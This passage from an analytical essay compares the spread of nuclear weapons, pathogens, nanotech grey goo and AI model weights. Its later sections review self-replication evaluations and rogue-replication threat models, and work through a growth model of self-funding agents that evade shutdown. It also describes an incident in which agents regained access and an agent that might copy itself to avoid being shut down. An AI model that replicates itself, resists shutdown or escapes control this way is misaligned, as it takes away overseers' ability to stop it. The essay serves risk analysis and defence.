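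The policy exempts purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless an "entity of concern" takes part. A scientist may therefore use a computer to design an organism that the policy would forbid anyone to make. The reasoning is presumably that a design alone infects nobody, just as a file of model weights does nothing until someone runs it. But Fuchs showed how useful a design can be to someone able to build from it.

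The contrast between the two fields annoys some biologists. In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, the virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026) retells the AI companies' year as if they had been working with viruses. A novel virus leaks from Lab 1 and infects a competing laboratory. Another virus from Lab 1 reaches Europe unnoticed because its hosts are not very sick. Lab 2 has its own leaks, and also boasts that it has engineered viruses too dangerous for anyone except a few powerful laboratories to know about. Labs 3 and 4 then announce breaches too. After each episode, an imaginary member of the public asks with growing alarm whether somebody should investigate or regulate the laboratories. Rasmussen writes that virologists must follow institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules, and may not take catastrophic risks.

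This is hard to answer as a complaint about accountability. A virology laboratory that had overlooked signs of trouble for weeks, and had learned from another institution's announcement that its organism might be loose, could expect an official investigation and probably closure during it. To its credit, OpenAI stopped the tests and the models involved, commissioned outside reviews and published a long report, but it decided on these steps itself.

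The satire is less reliable as a guide to what happened. Rasmussen portrays every computer that an agent entered as an infected host, but an infected host makes more virus, and Hugging Face's servers did not make more agents. Her picture of virology is also somewhat flattering, since Pirbright was a licensed site working under strict rules when its drains leaked. Regulation did, however, let officials suspend the site's licence and investigate the cause without needing its operators' agreement.

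## What a copy costs to make and to run

How far a dangerous thing spreads after it gets out depends partly on what the next copy costs. The total cost of making several copies of anything is

total cost = F + nc

where F is the cost of the first item, n is the number of further copies and c is the cost of each. With a film, for example, F is large and c is tiny, so almost all the expense comes before the first copy exists. The formula assumes that one maker produces all the copies. Proliferation brings in somebody new, so it also matters how much of F the newcomer has to pay again.

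### Warheads, cultures and models

By the end of 1945 the Manhattan Project had cost about $1.9 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money. Over four-fifths of this went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made enriched uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, received about 4%. Once the plants were running, each further bomb cost far less than the first, but the cost has never become small. In recent years the United States spent roughly $20 million or more on each of the several hundred B61 bombs it refurbished, even though it reused the old plutonium.

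A copied bomb design therefore saves a newcomer only a small part of F. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory tested how hard it was to design a bomb by asking a few young physicists with no weapons experience to do it from published sources. The laboratory considered their design workable.

With a pathogen, F may be large if scientists have engineered the organism, or small if somebody isolates it from a patient. After that, c is little more than the price of nutrients and a warm place to grow. The gut bacterium *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes in good conditions, so one cell can have more than a billion descendants in ten hours. Anyone who obtains a sample of the right strain avoids nearly all of F. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo in 1993, nobody seems to have caught the disease, apparently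 because the cult had grown a harmless strain that vets use as a vaccine.

For an AI model, F covers the research, the data and the training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. But c is only the cost of copying a file, and whoever copies it pays none of F.

A newcomer can also train a model equivalent to an existing one, and the cost of doing so falls quickly. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the largest version until November. That August, two graduate students at Brown University published their own version, which they had trained with about $50,000 of computing. By 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, could train a comparable model in a day for under $700. The cost of training a leading model, however, has gone up.

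| | Warhead | Pathogen culture | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the first (F) | Billions of dollars, mostly for material | Low if the organism exists in nature, higher if scientists must make it | Often millions of dollars, and far more for leading models |
| Cost of the next (c) | Millions of dollars | Very low | Very low for a file, but a running copy needs a server |
| What a newcomer still needs | With the design: uranium or plutonium | With a sample: nutrients and some skill | With the file: chips and electricity |

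### Copying a trillion-parameter model

Large 4, a model that Mistral released in October 2026, shows how far apart the costs of a file and a running copy are. Mistral (2026) gives its size as 1.05 trillion parameters, which are the individual numbers that make up the weights. If each takes up one byte, or eight bits, the file is 1.05 trillion bytes, or 1.05 terabytes. A one-gigabit internet line, which many households can buy, carries a billion bits a second. The download therefore takes

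(1.05 trillion bytes × 8 bits per byte) ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 8,400 seconds

or about 2.3 hours. A disk that can hold the file costs perhaps $100.

Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that Mistral trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia chips. As an illustration, if each chip cost $4 an hour to rent and training took 100 days, the computing alone would cost about $36 million, enough to buy disks for more than 360,000 copies.

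Mistral published the weights of Large 4 roughly as planned. It opened a hosted preview on 6 October. That day, Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead in open AI*, reported that the weights were due on 27 October, though Mistral itself promised them for the end of the month. News.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that they went up on Hugging Face on 29 October. The licence lets anyone run and modify the model, but companies need Mistral's agreement to sell access to it as a service.

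### Running it

To run the model at a reasonable speed, someone with a copy has to load the weights into memory that the chips can read quickly. Large 4 is a "mixture of experts": it contains many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). About 52 billion parameters, or 5% of the total, are active at any one step, which greatly reduces the computation needed. But the design doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the next token may use different networks and so all of them have to stay loaded.

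At one byte per parameter, Large 4's weights fill 1,050 gigabytes. A standard server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of chip memory, which leaves little room for the text the model is working on. Mistral recommends this kind of server for Large 4's predecessor, which has 675 billion parameters. News.at reports that every example in Large 4's documentation uses eight graphics processors, the type of chip that runs most AI models.

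Storing each number less precisely, which engineers call quantisation, also reduces the space the weights take up. At roughly four bits per parameter, the file shrinks to about 610 gigabytes, and Lautier reports that Mistral then asks for four of Nvidia's newer B200 or B300 chips, which are still data-centre hardware. An eight-chip server typically costs several hundred thousand dollars, thousands of times as much as the disk. Nvidia's B200 server draws up to about 14 kilowatts, as much as a dozen average American homes, and a thousand such servers would draw up to about 14 megawatts before cooling.

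Renting the eight-chip server instead of buying it costs $32 an hour, at the assumed hourly rate of $4 per chip. A small criminal group or a determined individual can afford that. A single loaded copy can also work on many requests at once, so running a hundred AI agents takes fewer than a hundred servers.

A patient user can also run the model with less memory by reading the weights from an ordinary disk. Each token requires reading about 52 gigabytes of weights. A fast consumer drive supplies perhaps 10 gigabytes a second, so the computer would take around five seconds per token and about an hour to write a page. That might be good enough for someone with one question, but it would be far too slow for an agent that must read thousands of files and try hundreds of commands.

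The file therefore spreads like any other information, but each running copy occupies hardware for as long as it works. A million people could have Large 4 on their disks without all being able to run it well. How much work the copies of a stolen or published model can do depends on how much suitable hardware their holders can buy, rent or break into, so the number of files in circulation is a poor measure of it.

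### How small capable models have become

Hardware requirements offer less protection as capable models get smaller. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* compares several open models on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The preview of Large 4 scored 38. GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model less than a third of its size, scored 42, while a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters scored 36. Mistral improved Large 4 between the preview and the release, so the comparison with GLM-5.3-Flash is slightly unfair to it, but size is still a poor guide to ability.

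GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters. At one byte each, they would fit in the 512 gigabytes of memory in the largest Mac Studio, a desktop computer. Compressed versions of Large 4 fit in the same machine. Lautier describes versions from Unsloth, a company that compresses models, that take up 302 to 378 gigabytes at about two bits per parameter, and one that takes up 233 gigabytes. Nobody had published a measurement of how much ability the model loses when compressed, so these files don't yet show that a desktop can run Large 4 at close to its full ability.

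Unsloth's *Mistral 3.5* lists 80 gigabytes of memory for a four-bit version of a 128-billion-parameter model. Mistral's *Magistral Small 2509 GGUF* describes a 24-billion-parameter model from 2025, trained to reason step by step. Once quantised, it fits on a single gaming graphics card or a MacBook with 32 gigabytes of memory. Running a model like this is nearly as hard to control as copying its file, because people already have suitable machines at home.

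Hardware is the strongest limit on running the most capable models and large numbers of agents. In the long run, it will do little to stop any particular ability from spreading if developers keep fitting that ability into smaller models.

### Why nobody can verify deletion

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models come with "no undo button". If Mistral removed Large 4 from Hugging Face, that would only stop new downloads from one website. Licences don't help much either. The paper mentions allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence prohibited.

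Even if every holder agreed to delete the file, nobody could check that they had. Nuclear disarmament is easier to check. South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and admitted to them in 1993. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency could compare the uranium in the country's stores with the records of the plant that had enriched it. The calculations were difficult and left some uncertainty, but they were possible because uranium can't be copied like a file, and whatever the plant had produced had to be somewhere.

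Such a sum doesn't work for a file, because copying it uses nothing up. A website's download counter records how often people downloaded the file from that site, but not how many copies they made afterwards. Holders can prove that they have a file by computing its digital fingerprint, but this doesn't prove that they have no other copies. Searching other people's disks for the fingerprint would not work well even if it were legal, because quantising the model or training it a little further changes the fingerprint completely.

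In 2010 the computer scientists Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a way to verify that a small device has deleted its old contents. The device fills its whole memory with fresh random data and then proves that it holds all of it. An inspector who knows how much memory the device has can conclude that no room is left for the old contents. The method cannot detect copies on machines the inspector doesn't know about.

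Pathogens are somewhere in between. Officials can count vials, but a laboratory can regrow its stock from a single vial that they miss. The forgotten smallpox vials found near Washington in 2014 had gone uncounted for decades.

A developer that is unsure whether to publish a model's weights has a good reason to wait, because it can publish them later but cannot take them back. A hosted preview preserves this choice. Mistral could still have withdrawn Large 4 during its three-week preview in October 2026, but not after it published the weights on 29 October. Waiting works less well when several developers have similar models because, as Özcan and colleagues point out, one company may publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

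A release that cannot be reversed may not stay dangerous. Many copies of GPT-2 still exist, but few people worry about them now. However, the people who had copies lost interest because better models became available, which is not reassuring if the better models are open too.

### What a copy lets its holder do

Someone with a model's weights can run the model and adjust it, but needs the original training data to rebuild it or change its basic design. In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) compare having the weights to having a cake without the recipe, since nobody can reliably work out the ingredients and method from the cake. They argue that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3.

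This does limit what a leak gives away, but less than the cake comparison suggests. During the October preview, Mistral spent three weeks training Large 4 by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer tasks, rose from 28% to 41%, according to Lautier. This kind of training starts from the finished weights and does not need the original data. An outsider with enough chips and skill could do something similar, so a published model may become more capable after its release.

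Someone who steals a bomb design has the instructions but still has to build the bomb. A virus carries the instructions for making more of it in its own genetic material, which scientists can read and store as text, so biologists had to deal with dangerous information well before anyone argued about model weights.

### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison were preparing to publish work in which they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. In December the US government's biosecurity advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to print the conclusions without the details others would need to repeat the work, the first time it had made such a request.

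The viruses themselves were locked in secure laboratories, but the board worried that a complete paper would lower F for a newcomer by sparing them much of the work. Supporters of full publication replied that health officials needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. One compromise would have been to share the details only with people who had a good reason to have them, but nobody found a practical way to decide who these people were or to stop them from passing the information on.

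In February 2012 a group of mostly flu experts met at the World Health Organization and supported publishing both papers in full. The board reviewed revised versions in March and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by the end of June.

In 2012, the Dutch government treated Fouchier's manuscript as an export and told him to apply for a licence before sending it to *Science*, under rules that also cover equipment and materials with military uses. He applied under protest and received the licence. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court later set that ruling aside without deciding whether a scientific paper can require an export licence.

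### The horsepox paper

In January 2018 the journal *PLOS ONE* published a paper in which David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta described making horsepox virus from DNA they ordered from a company. Horsepox is related to smallpox but is not considered a serious danger to people. The team, which worked with a drug company, wanted to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. The work reportedly took about half a year and cost around $100,000.

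Critics worried about smallpox, because scientists had published its genome in the 1990s and the method that worked for horsepox would probably work for it too. They also doubted that the world needed another smallpox vaccine badly enough to justify the risk. Evans argued that such work had been possible for some time and that governments should recognise this. A team in New York had already made the much smaller poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002. The journal's reviewers of dual-use research concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks.

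By then, withholding the paper could have achieved only part of what the critics wanted. Evans had told a World Health Organization committee about the work in 2016, and the news had become public in 2017. The details still mattered, but people already knew that a virus of this size could be made from scratch.

The paper also changed what destroying the last official stocks of smallpox would achieve. Governments have argued for decades about whether the United States and Russia should destroy them. Even if every vial were destroyed, somebody with the published genome might be able to make the virus again. Like a file of model weights, the genome is stored on too many disks for anyone to list.

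### Files, machines and skill

The genome of a pox virus can be stored as a file, and a laboratory with a DNA synthesiser can turn that file into a virus, much as a server turns a file of weights into a running model. Pox viruses are therefore an exception to the common claim that AI differs from older dangers because, unlike physical things, software can be copied.

Making a virus from its published genome takes more skill than running an AI model from its published weights. Evans's laboratory had long experience with poxviruses, and the $100,000 did not include the years spent gaining it. Much of this knowledge comes from practice and never appears in a paper. Running an open-weight model also takes some skill, but free software automates most of the process, and a competent engineer with the right server can have the model running the same day.

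Once the virus exists, though, it no longer needs the synthesiser, whereas a model needs its chips for as long as it runs.

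## Grey goo and self-copying AI

The machine in the grey goo scenario would find its own materials and energy and use them to build complete copies of itself. It would not need living cells, as a virus does, or chips made by somebody else, as an AI model does. The engineer K. Eric Drexler described this danger in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. In 2004 he argued that such a machine would not arise by accident, because nobody making useful products would need one. Only part of that argument applies to AI.

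### Drexler's arithmetic

Drexler called his imagined machine an assembler. The nanotechnology researchers Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote his description at length. A robot arm a hundred atoms long takes molecules from a conveyor belt and bonds them into place, following instructions coded on a molecular tape. To copy itself, an assembler would need several arms, a tape reader and a simple computer. Drexler put the total at under 150 million atoms and then allowed a billion, to leave a margin for error. At a million atoms per second, one copy takes

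1 billion atoms ÷ 1 million atoms per second = 1,000 seconds

or about 17 minutes, roughly as long as a fast-growing bacterium takes to divide.

In ten hours, one assembler working alone would make 36 copies. But the copies build copies too, so the number doubles every 1,000 seconds, and after 36 doublings there are

2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion machines

Drexler calculated that the replicators would weigh a ton within a day and more than the Earth within two, but added that the bottle of chemicals they floated in would run dry long before then. They could multiply this fast only while supplies lasted, so the danger depends on what they could use outside the bottle. Drexler feared replicators that could feed on almost any living thing and reduce the biosphere to dust within days.

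### What would slow grey goo down

Nobody checked this fear against physics in detail until the debate over Joy's essay in 2000. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) calculated how quickly replicators could consume all life on the Earth's surface, a process he called ecophagy.

Living matter would be the replicators' main food, because it supplies both the carbon and the energy they need to build copies. Carbon makes up about 23% of living things by weight but only 0.03% of the Earth's crust, and ordinary rock contains almost no usable energy. Freitas put the mass of all living things at 5 trillion tonnes. The smallest replicator he thought plausible has about 70 million atoms and copies itself in 100 seconds, ten times faster than Drexler's. If nothing held it back, one such machine and its copies could convert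 the whole biosphere in about two hours.

Distance would slow the spread of grey goo, at least after an accident. Replicators drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second would need about a month to reach the whole planet from one place. Releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut that to 40 minutes, so distance would not protect against a well-prepared attack. A shortage of some elements could also slow replication. The designs Freitas looked at need much more sulphur than living things contain, and waiting for it could make each copy take up to 41 times as long.

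Heat sets the strictest limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 megajoules, roughly five times the energy stored in a kilogram of wood. For the whole biosphere, that comes to

100 million joules per kg × 5 × 10¹⁵ kg = 5 × 10²³ joules

Spread over 20 months, this energy comes to about 10¹⁶ watts, or about 6% of the sunlight reaching the Earth and around 500 times the power humanity uses. It would warm the planet by about 4°C. Faster replicators would warm it more. If the last doubling took only 12 days, the average surface temperature would reach the boiling point of water.

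Exponential growth would therefore stop early. One of Freitas's examples caps the average temperature at 27°C. Heat begins to limit the replicators when they have converted only 0.001% of living matter. The remaining 17 or so doublings would have taken less than half an hour at the original speed, but now take seven months.

Heat also makes the replicators easy to find. Freitas wanted satellites to watch the Earth's surface for unexplained hot spots, and researchers to prepare defensive machines that would destroy replicators without copying themselves. He worked out how many defenders would be enough to stop a population from growing:

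mass of defenders ≥ (time to destroy one replicator ÷ time to copy one) × mass of replicators

Whether defenders can stop replicators from spreading depends on how the speed of destruction compares with the speed of copying. If destroying a replicator took 10 seconds and copying one took 1,000, for example, the defenders would need only 1% of the replicators' mass. The same comparison determines whether a population of self-copying AI agents grows.

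Freitas concluded that every scenario he examined left time for early detection, but some of his figures are less reassuring. The estimate of 100 megajoules is for designs that engineers could foresee in 2000. If replicators wasted a thousandth as much energy, which Drexler thought possible in theory, the last doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the water. Freitas knew of no design that efficient. In an email discussion of the paper, Peter McCluskey questioned whether all the heat would slow the goo as Freitas assumed, and thought that goo might be able to spread faster if it did not have to avoid detection.

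The scenario that Freitas called grey dust leaves the least time to respond. Solar-powered replicators float in the air and build copies of themselves from the gases around them. Instruments would detect the dimming once the dust covered about 1% of the sky, and 3.5 hours later the dust would cover all of it. More sensitive dust monitors might detect it sooner, but Freitas's remedy, a planet-wide net of defensive machines launched from about a million sites, would still have to be ready beforehand. Freitas and Merkle quote Bill Joy's reply that a shield of this kind "appears to be so outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone deploying it.

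Freitas also recommended an immediate international moratorium on building free-living artificial replicators, but he exempted software simulations, which he considered essential preparation. Like Joy, he worried about physical replicators, and he treated software ones as the safe alternative.

### Why Drexler dropped the accident

By 2000 Drexler himself had moved away from free-floating assemblers. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published "Safe exponential manufacturing". The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) reproduces the paper's abstract and explains the change. Drexler's early assemblers copied themselves because he had modelled them on living cells. Later work showed that nanoscale manufacturing didn't need to imitate cells.

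Engineers had wanted assemblers to copy themselves because each one makes so little that a useful amount of product takes enormous numbers of them. Phoenix and Drexler proposed a factory the size of a desktop printer, in which nanoscale arms sit along conveyor belts and join small parts into larger ones. The factory could make parts for another factory, so production could still grow exponentially. But it couldn't move, it would need electricity and purified materials from outside, and its arms wouldn't work if they were removed.

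A free-living replicator would have to carry its own systems for digestion, protection and travel, none of which help it make products, so anyone who wants products would build the factory instead. The early machines developed along the way would be tools that cannot work by themselves, so no step would come close to producing grey goo by mistake. In *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a press release from the Institute of Physics, Phoenix says that runaway replication would require "a deliberate and difficult engineering process, not an accident".

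In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004), Drexler accepts that physics permits grey goo, but calls the scenario "an obsolete distraction" from what people might do with nanotechnology on purpose. He was more worried about states using nanotechnology-based factories to make huge quantities of ordinary weapons that don't copy themselves. He also regretted the name, and thought that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention. He and Phoenix still wanted governments to ban building anything like a dangerous replicator.

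The 2004 argument is good on accidental release but weaker on malicious release. Freitas and Merkle agree that manufacturing can be safe, but point out that a safe design doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous one. They quote the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's own warning about irresponsible hobbyists, which cites the large number of computer viruses and worms as evidence that some people enjoy releasing things that copy themselves. Few of those people needed a commercial reason, but they did need the work to be easy enough for a hobbyist, and building a free-living nanomachine would be very hard.

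### What a free-living replicator needs

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology listed five capabilities that grey goo would have to combine in one small package. An AI that sustained itself without its developer would need to obtain its weights, hardware and money, and to avoid shutdown. The two lists match fairly well:

| Capability | Grey goo | Self-sustaining AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Carries complete blueprints and a computer to read them | Obtains its weights and the software that runs them |
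| Metabolism | Breaks down whatever chemicals it finds into usable material | Earns or otherwise obtains money |
| Fabrication | Builds a new machine from that material | Obtains hardware and starts a working copy on it |
| Mobility | Travels through the environment | Sends its files to other computers |
| Shell | Keeps out ultraviolet light and harmful chemicals | Avoids shutdown by hosting companies, its developer or the authorities |

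Every grey goo machine would contain its own blueprints, but an AI agent doesn't normally have access to the weights of the model that directs it. To copy itself, an agent that uses a hosted model would have to steal the weights from the developer. If the model is open-weight, the agent can download them like anyone else.

The comparison is weakest on fabrication, because grey goo would build all of its own hardware, while an AI runs on chips that people have designed, manufactured and plugged in. An AI can therefore start copying itself much more easily, without the hardest engineering in Drexler's scenario. But the copying would have to stop when suitable chips ran out, as it would in Drexler's example when the bottle of chemicals ran dry, and only human factories can make more chips. An AI that destroyed or drove away the companies supplying its chips and electricity would soon stop running.

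### Whether the 2004 argument works for AI

Phoenix and Drexler's point about usefulness applies reasonably well to AI. A company that wants more work from an AI model can start more copies on its own servers. It gains nothing from copies that pay for their own servers, keep their earnings and resist being switched off. A hosted model is a little like the desktop factory, in that it is productive but depends on outside supplies that its owner controls.

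Their point about difficulty applies much less well to AI. A nanofactory doesn't need a protective shell or a digestive system, so nobody would develop these parts while making a better factory. But companies want AI agents that can rent servers, install software, handle payments and keep a service going when something breaks. An agent that can do these jobs for a customer has most of the abilities in the table, even though nobody set out to build a replicator. The light bulb comparison also fails, because a file of weights will run on any server with enough memory, no matter who owns it.

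*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) shows that ordinary work can come close to self-copying. It defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. In one test scenario, the agent balances the load on a service that runs AI models, a job that normally includes starting extra copies of busy models. In another, an automated process keeps shutting services down to free up resources, so the agent is constantly at risk of being shut down. An administrator might approve of the agent starting a copy in the first scenario but be alarmed by it in the second.

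An AI agent might have every ability in the table and never use them to copy itself, whereas grey goo would copy itself because someone had designed it to. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had not yet found evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) says that leading agents have already attempted to replicate in controlled evaluations. The two statements are compatible, because researchers often tell the agent to copy itself in these evaluations or give it a reason to. An agent with a long task might also find its own reason to copy itself, since it can't finish the task if someone shuts it down.

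Somebody might also build a self-sustaining agent on purpose. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) suggest people might do this for profit or as an open-ended experiment, and compare the second motive with the early days of Bitcoin. They describe arrangements in which each copy keeps what it earns, all the copies share one digital wallet with the developer, or each copy keeps a private wallet and pays the developer part of its surplus. They expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first.

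This partly supports Phoenix and Drexler, since a fully independent agent earns its maker nothing. The developer can also easily stop copies that use a shared wallet by taking the money out. Copies with private wallets are more troubling because the developer can profit from them, a commercial incentive that grey goo lacked, but cannot cut off their funds.

The accident that Drexler ruled out for nanotechnology is therefore more plausible for AI. An agent built for ordinary business tasks could turn out to be able to copy itself, and its developer might learn this only by testing it.

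### Tests of self-copying

In November 2024 METR, one of the organisations that later investigated the Hugging Face incident, published a threat model for "rogue replication", a step-by-step account of how it could cause harm. A model's weights get out of the developer's control, and copies of the model earn money through legal work or crime and spend it on more hardware. The copies spread across so many places that the authorities cannot find and stop them all. METR saw no decisive barrier to the copies reaching a very large population if they were good enough to compete with people for the money. It based this view on argument and estimates, and did not test whether any existing model could take these steps.

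AISI built a set of tests called RepliBench to measure the separate abilities that self-copying requires. Its 20 evaluations cover four areas: obtaining weights, obtaining compute, copying the model onto that compute, and keeping access to it. In one task, a model has to buy computing time from a cloud provider, and in another it has to pass the identity checks that financial companies run on new customers.

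AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two leading models were succeeding more than 60% of the time.

That is a large increase in little over two years, but a score of 60% does not mean a 60% chance of escaping. AISI tests simplified versions of the tasks separately, whereas an escaping model would have to complete the real ones in sequence without anyone noticing. If a model had an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages, it would pass all four only 13% of the time. The models did best at obtaining money and compute, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. AISI judged that the models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

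These results are more than a year old, and agents have since become much better at long tasks. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents regained access by using what earlier agents had left behind, although keeping access was one of the stages where the models AISI tested had been weakest. The incident provided no evidence about whether agents could also move a model's weights to new hardware and run them there.

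In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai made the more dramatic claim that AI systems had already crossed the "red line" of self-replication. They took two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, gave them software tools, and instructed them to copy themselves. Each model produced a separate running copy in at least half of its trials.

Few people doubt that the copies ran, but many dispute what this proves. The model's weights were already on the computer, the agent had permission to use the machine, and it didn't have to pay for anything or hide from anyone. Under these conditions, self-replication amounts to copying files and starting a program, though the models had to solve practical problems along the way. In terms of the table, the Fudan experiment tested fabrication and supplied almost everything else. It therefore doesn't show that either model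 could have survived on the internet. Still, fabrication isn't trivial, since models had trouble installing themselves on new machines in AISI's tests.

Newer experiments remove some of this help. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, models broke into computers in different places and copied themselves from one to the next. According to the paper, AISI treats self-replication as a possible precursor to AI systems evading human control. Earlier versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks also listed it as an ability that requires safeguards.

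### Whether agents can pay their way

An agent that rents its hardware needs an income. Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding when the revenue it can expect over some period at least covers its costs:

expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

The last item is easy to overlook. An agent that finishes a $50 job at the third attempt has paid for all three.

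An agent that meets this condition reaches only the second of the four levels that Qu and colleagues describe. At the first level, a person pays for everything and can end the agent by closing an account. At the second, the agent has its own money but still runs on one server, so shutting down that server stops it. At the third, it can start copies elsewhere. At the fourth, it can also change its methods when companies block the old ones.

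Qu and colleagues argue that the pieces of the necessary technology already exist. Digital wallets, for instance, let anyone who holds a secret key spend the money without giving a name. But they admit there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark in which agents attempt complete freelance projects such as 3D animation and architectural design. In 2025, a leading agent completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard, though later agents may do considerably better.

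Their most concrete example of earnings is an agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. They also mention a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run. Running a similar agent continuously on that model would cost about $168 a week, leaving about $32 before paying for tools, storage or failed attempts. One good week doesn't show that the income would last, and websites have good reason to stop paying for thousands of machine-written posts.

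*OpenLife* (2026) describes agents that ran for a long time on shrinking budgets. Each time an agent woke, it had no memory, so it read its previous self's diary to learn who it was and what it had been doing. When money ran short and logins began to fail, the agents wrote less, tried to write things that only they could produce, moved to websites that suited them better, and put more effort into relationships. One agent earned its first income.

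This shows some ability to adapt, which Qu and colleagues place at their highest level. But the evidence comes from selected episodes in the agents' logs, and a first income falls far short of covering all of an agent's costs. The agents also raised the problem of how to distinguish an autonomous agent from a person who types instructions to a model and presents the results as the agent's own work. Readers of stories about AIs earning their own living face the same problem.

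Software doesn't necessarily need much intelligence to earn money. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software that sells a file-distribution service, rents servers with the proceeds and puts copies of itself on them. A person starts the first copy, and after that only economic settings inherited from copy to copy control the network. The developers ran the real code on replicas of the Bitcoin network and of a market for rented servers. Such tests can show whether the code works and whether income can cover expenses, but not how real hosting companies would react to a customer that keeps multiplying. The software is also far smaller and cheaper to run than a leading AI model, so its success would be little evidence about whether such a model could cover its own costs.

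### A simple model of growth

Income, costs and shutdowns can be combined in one equation. Let N be the number of running copies. Each copy earns r dollars a day and costs c dollars a day to run, so it saves r − c. Starting another copy costs k dollars, which might include a deposit on a server, new accounts and some failed attempts. Each day, hosting companies or the authorities shut down a fraction s of the copies. If the copies spend all their savings on new copies, the population changes at the rate

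dN/dt = [(r − c)/k − s]N

The term (r − c)/k is the number of new copies that each existing copy can pay for per day. The population grows if this number is larger than s. Qu and colleagues state the same condition, that an agent's line persists if its replication rate exceeds its takedown rate. The condition also resembles Freitas's calculation for defensive machines, which compares the time needed to destroy a replicator with the time the replicator needs to copy itself.

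Nobody has measured these quantities for real agents, so the following values are invented. Suppose that r = $120, c = $100, k = $400 and s = 0.03, or 3% a day. Then

(120 − 100)/400 − 0.03 = 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02 per day

and the population doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.02, or about 35 days. A copy needs 20 days to save $400 and lasts 33 days on average, so a typical copy has time to replace itself and save towards another. If the shutdown rate rises to 6%, a copy lasts only 17 days on average. Most copies then disappear before they have paid for a successor, and the population shrinks.

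Small changes in the other quantities have large effects too:

| Change from the first example | Growth per day | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2% | Doubles in about 35 days |
| Shutdown rate rises from 3% to 6% | −1% | Halves in about 69 days |
| Earnings fall from $120 to $108 | −1% | Halves in about 69 days |
| Cost of starting a copy rises from $400 to $800 | −0.5% | Halves in about 139 days |
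| Earnings rise from $120 to $140 | +7% | Doubles in about 10 days |

A 10% fall in earnings has the same effect here as doubling the shutdown rate, because the copies' profit margins are narrow. So defenders don't have to find every copy. They can also make copies less profitable or make new accounts more expensive to open. For the same reason, however, a modest rise in earnings or a fall in the price of computing could turn a shrinking population into a fast-growing one. An agent that broke into other people's computers would avoid most of its running costs.

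Even in the favourable example, the agents multiply far more slowly than grey goo. The 36 doublings that took Drexler's assemblers ten hours would take the agents about 3.4 years, and they would run out of chips and paying customers well before then. As copies compete for the same work and servers, r falls and c rises. The equation holds both constant, so it describes only the early stage, when there are too few copies to affect prices.

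Chance also matters when there are few copies. If new copies and shutdowns occur at random at the rates in the first example, a population that starts with one copy has a 60% chance of dying out (0.03 ÷ 0.05), even though the average population grows. With ten copies at the start, the chance is about 0.6% (0.6¹⁰). A single escaped copy would therefore be quite likely to die out, while someone who deliberately started a few dozen could count on some surviving.

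That calculation assumes that shutdowns are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one AI model. They would probably use the same few hosting companies, payment services and ways of earning money. A payment company that learned to recognise one copy could close the accounts of hundreds on the same day. Copies that varied their methods would be harder to catch all at once, which is why Qu and colleagues treat the ability to adapt as the last step towards an agent that nobody can easily stop.

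## Epidemics, computer worms and AI agents

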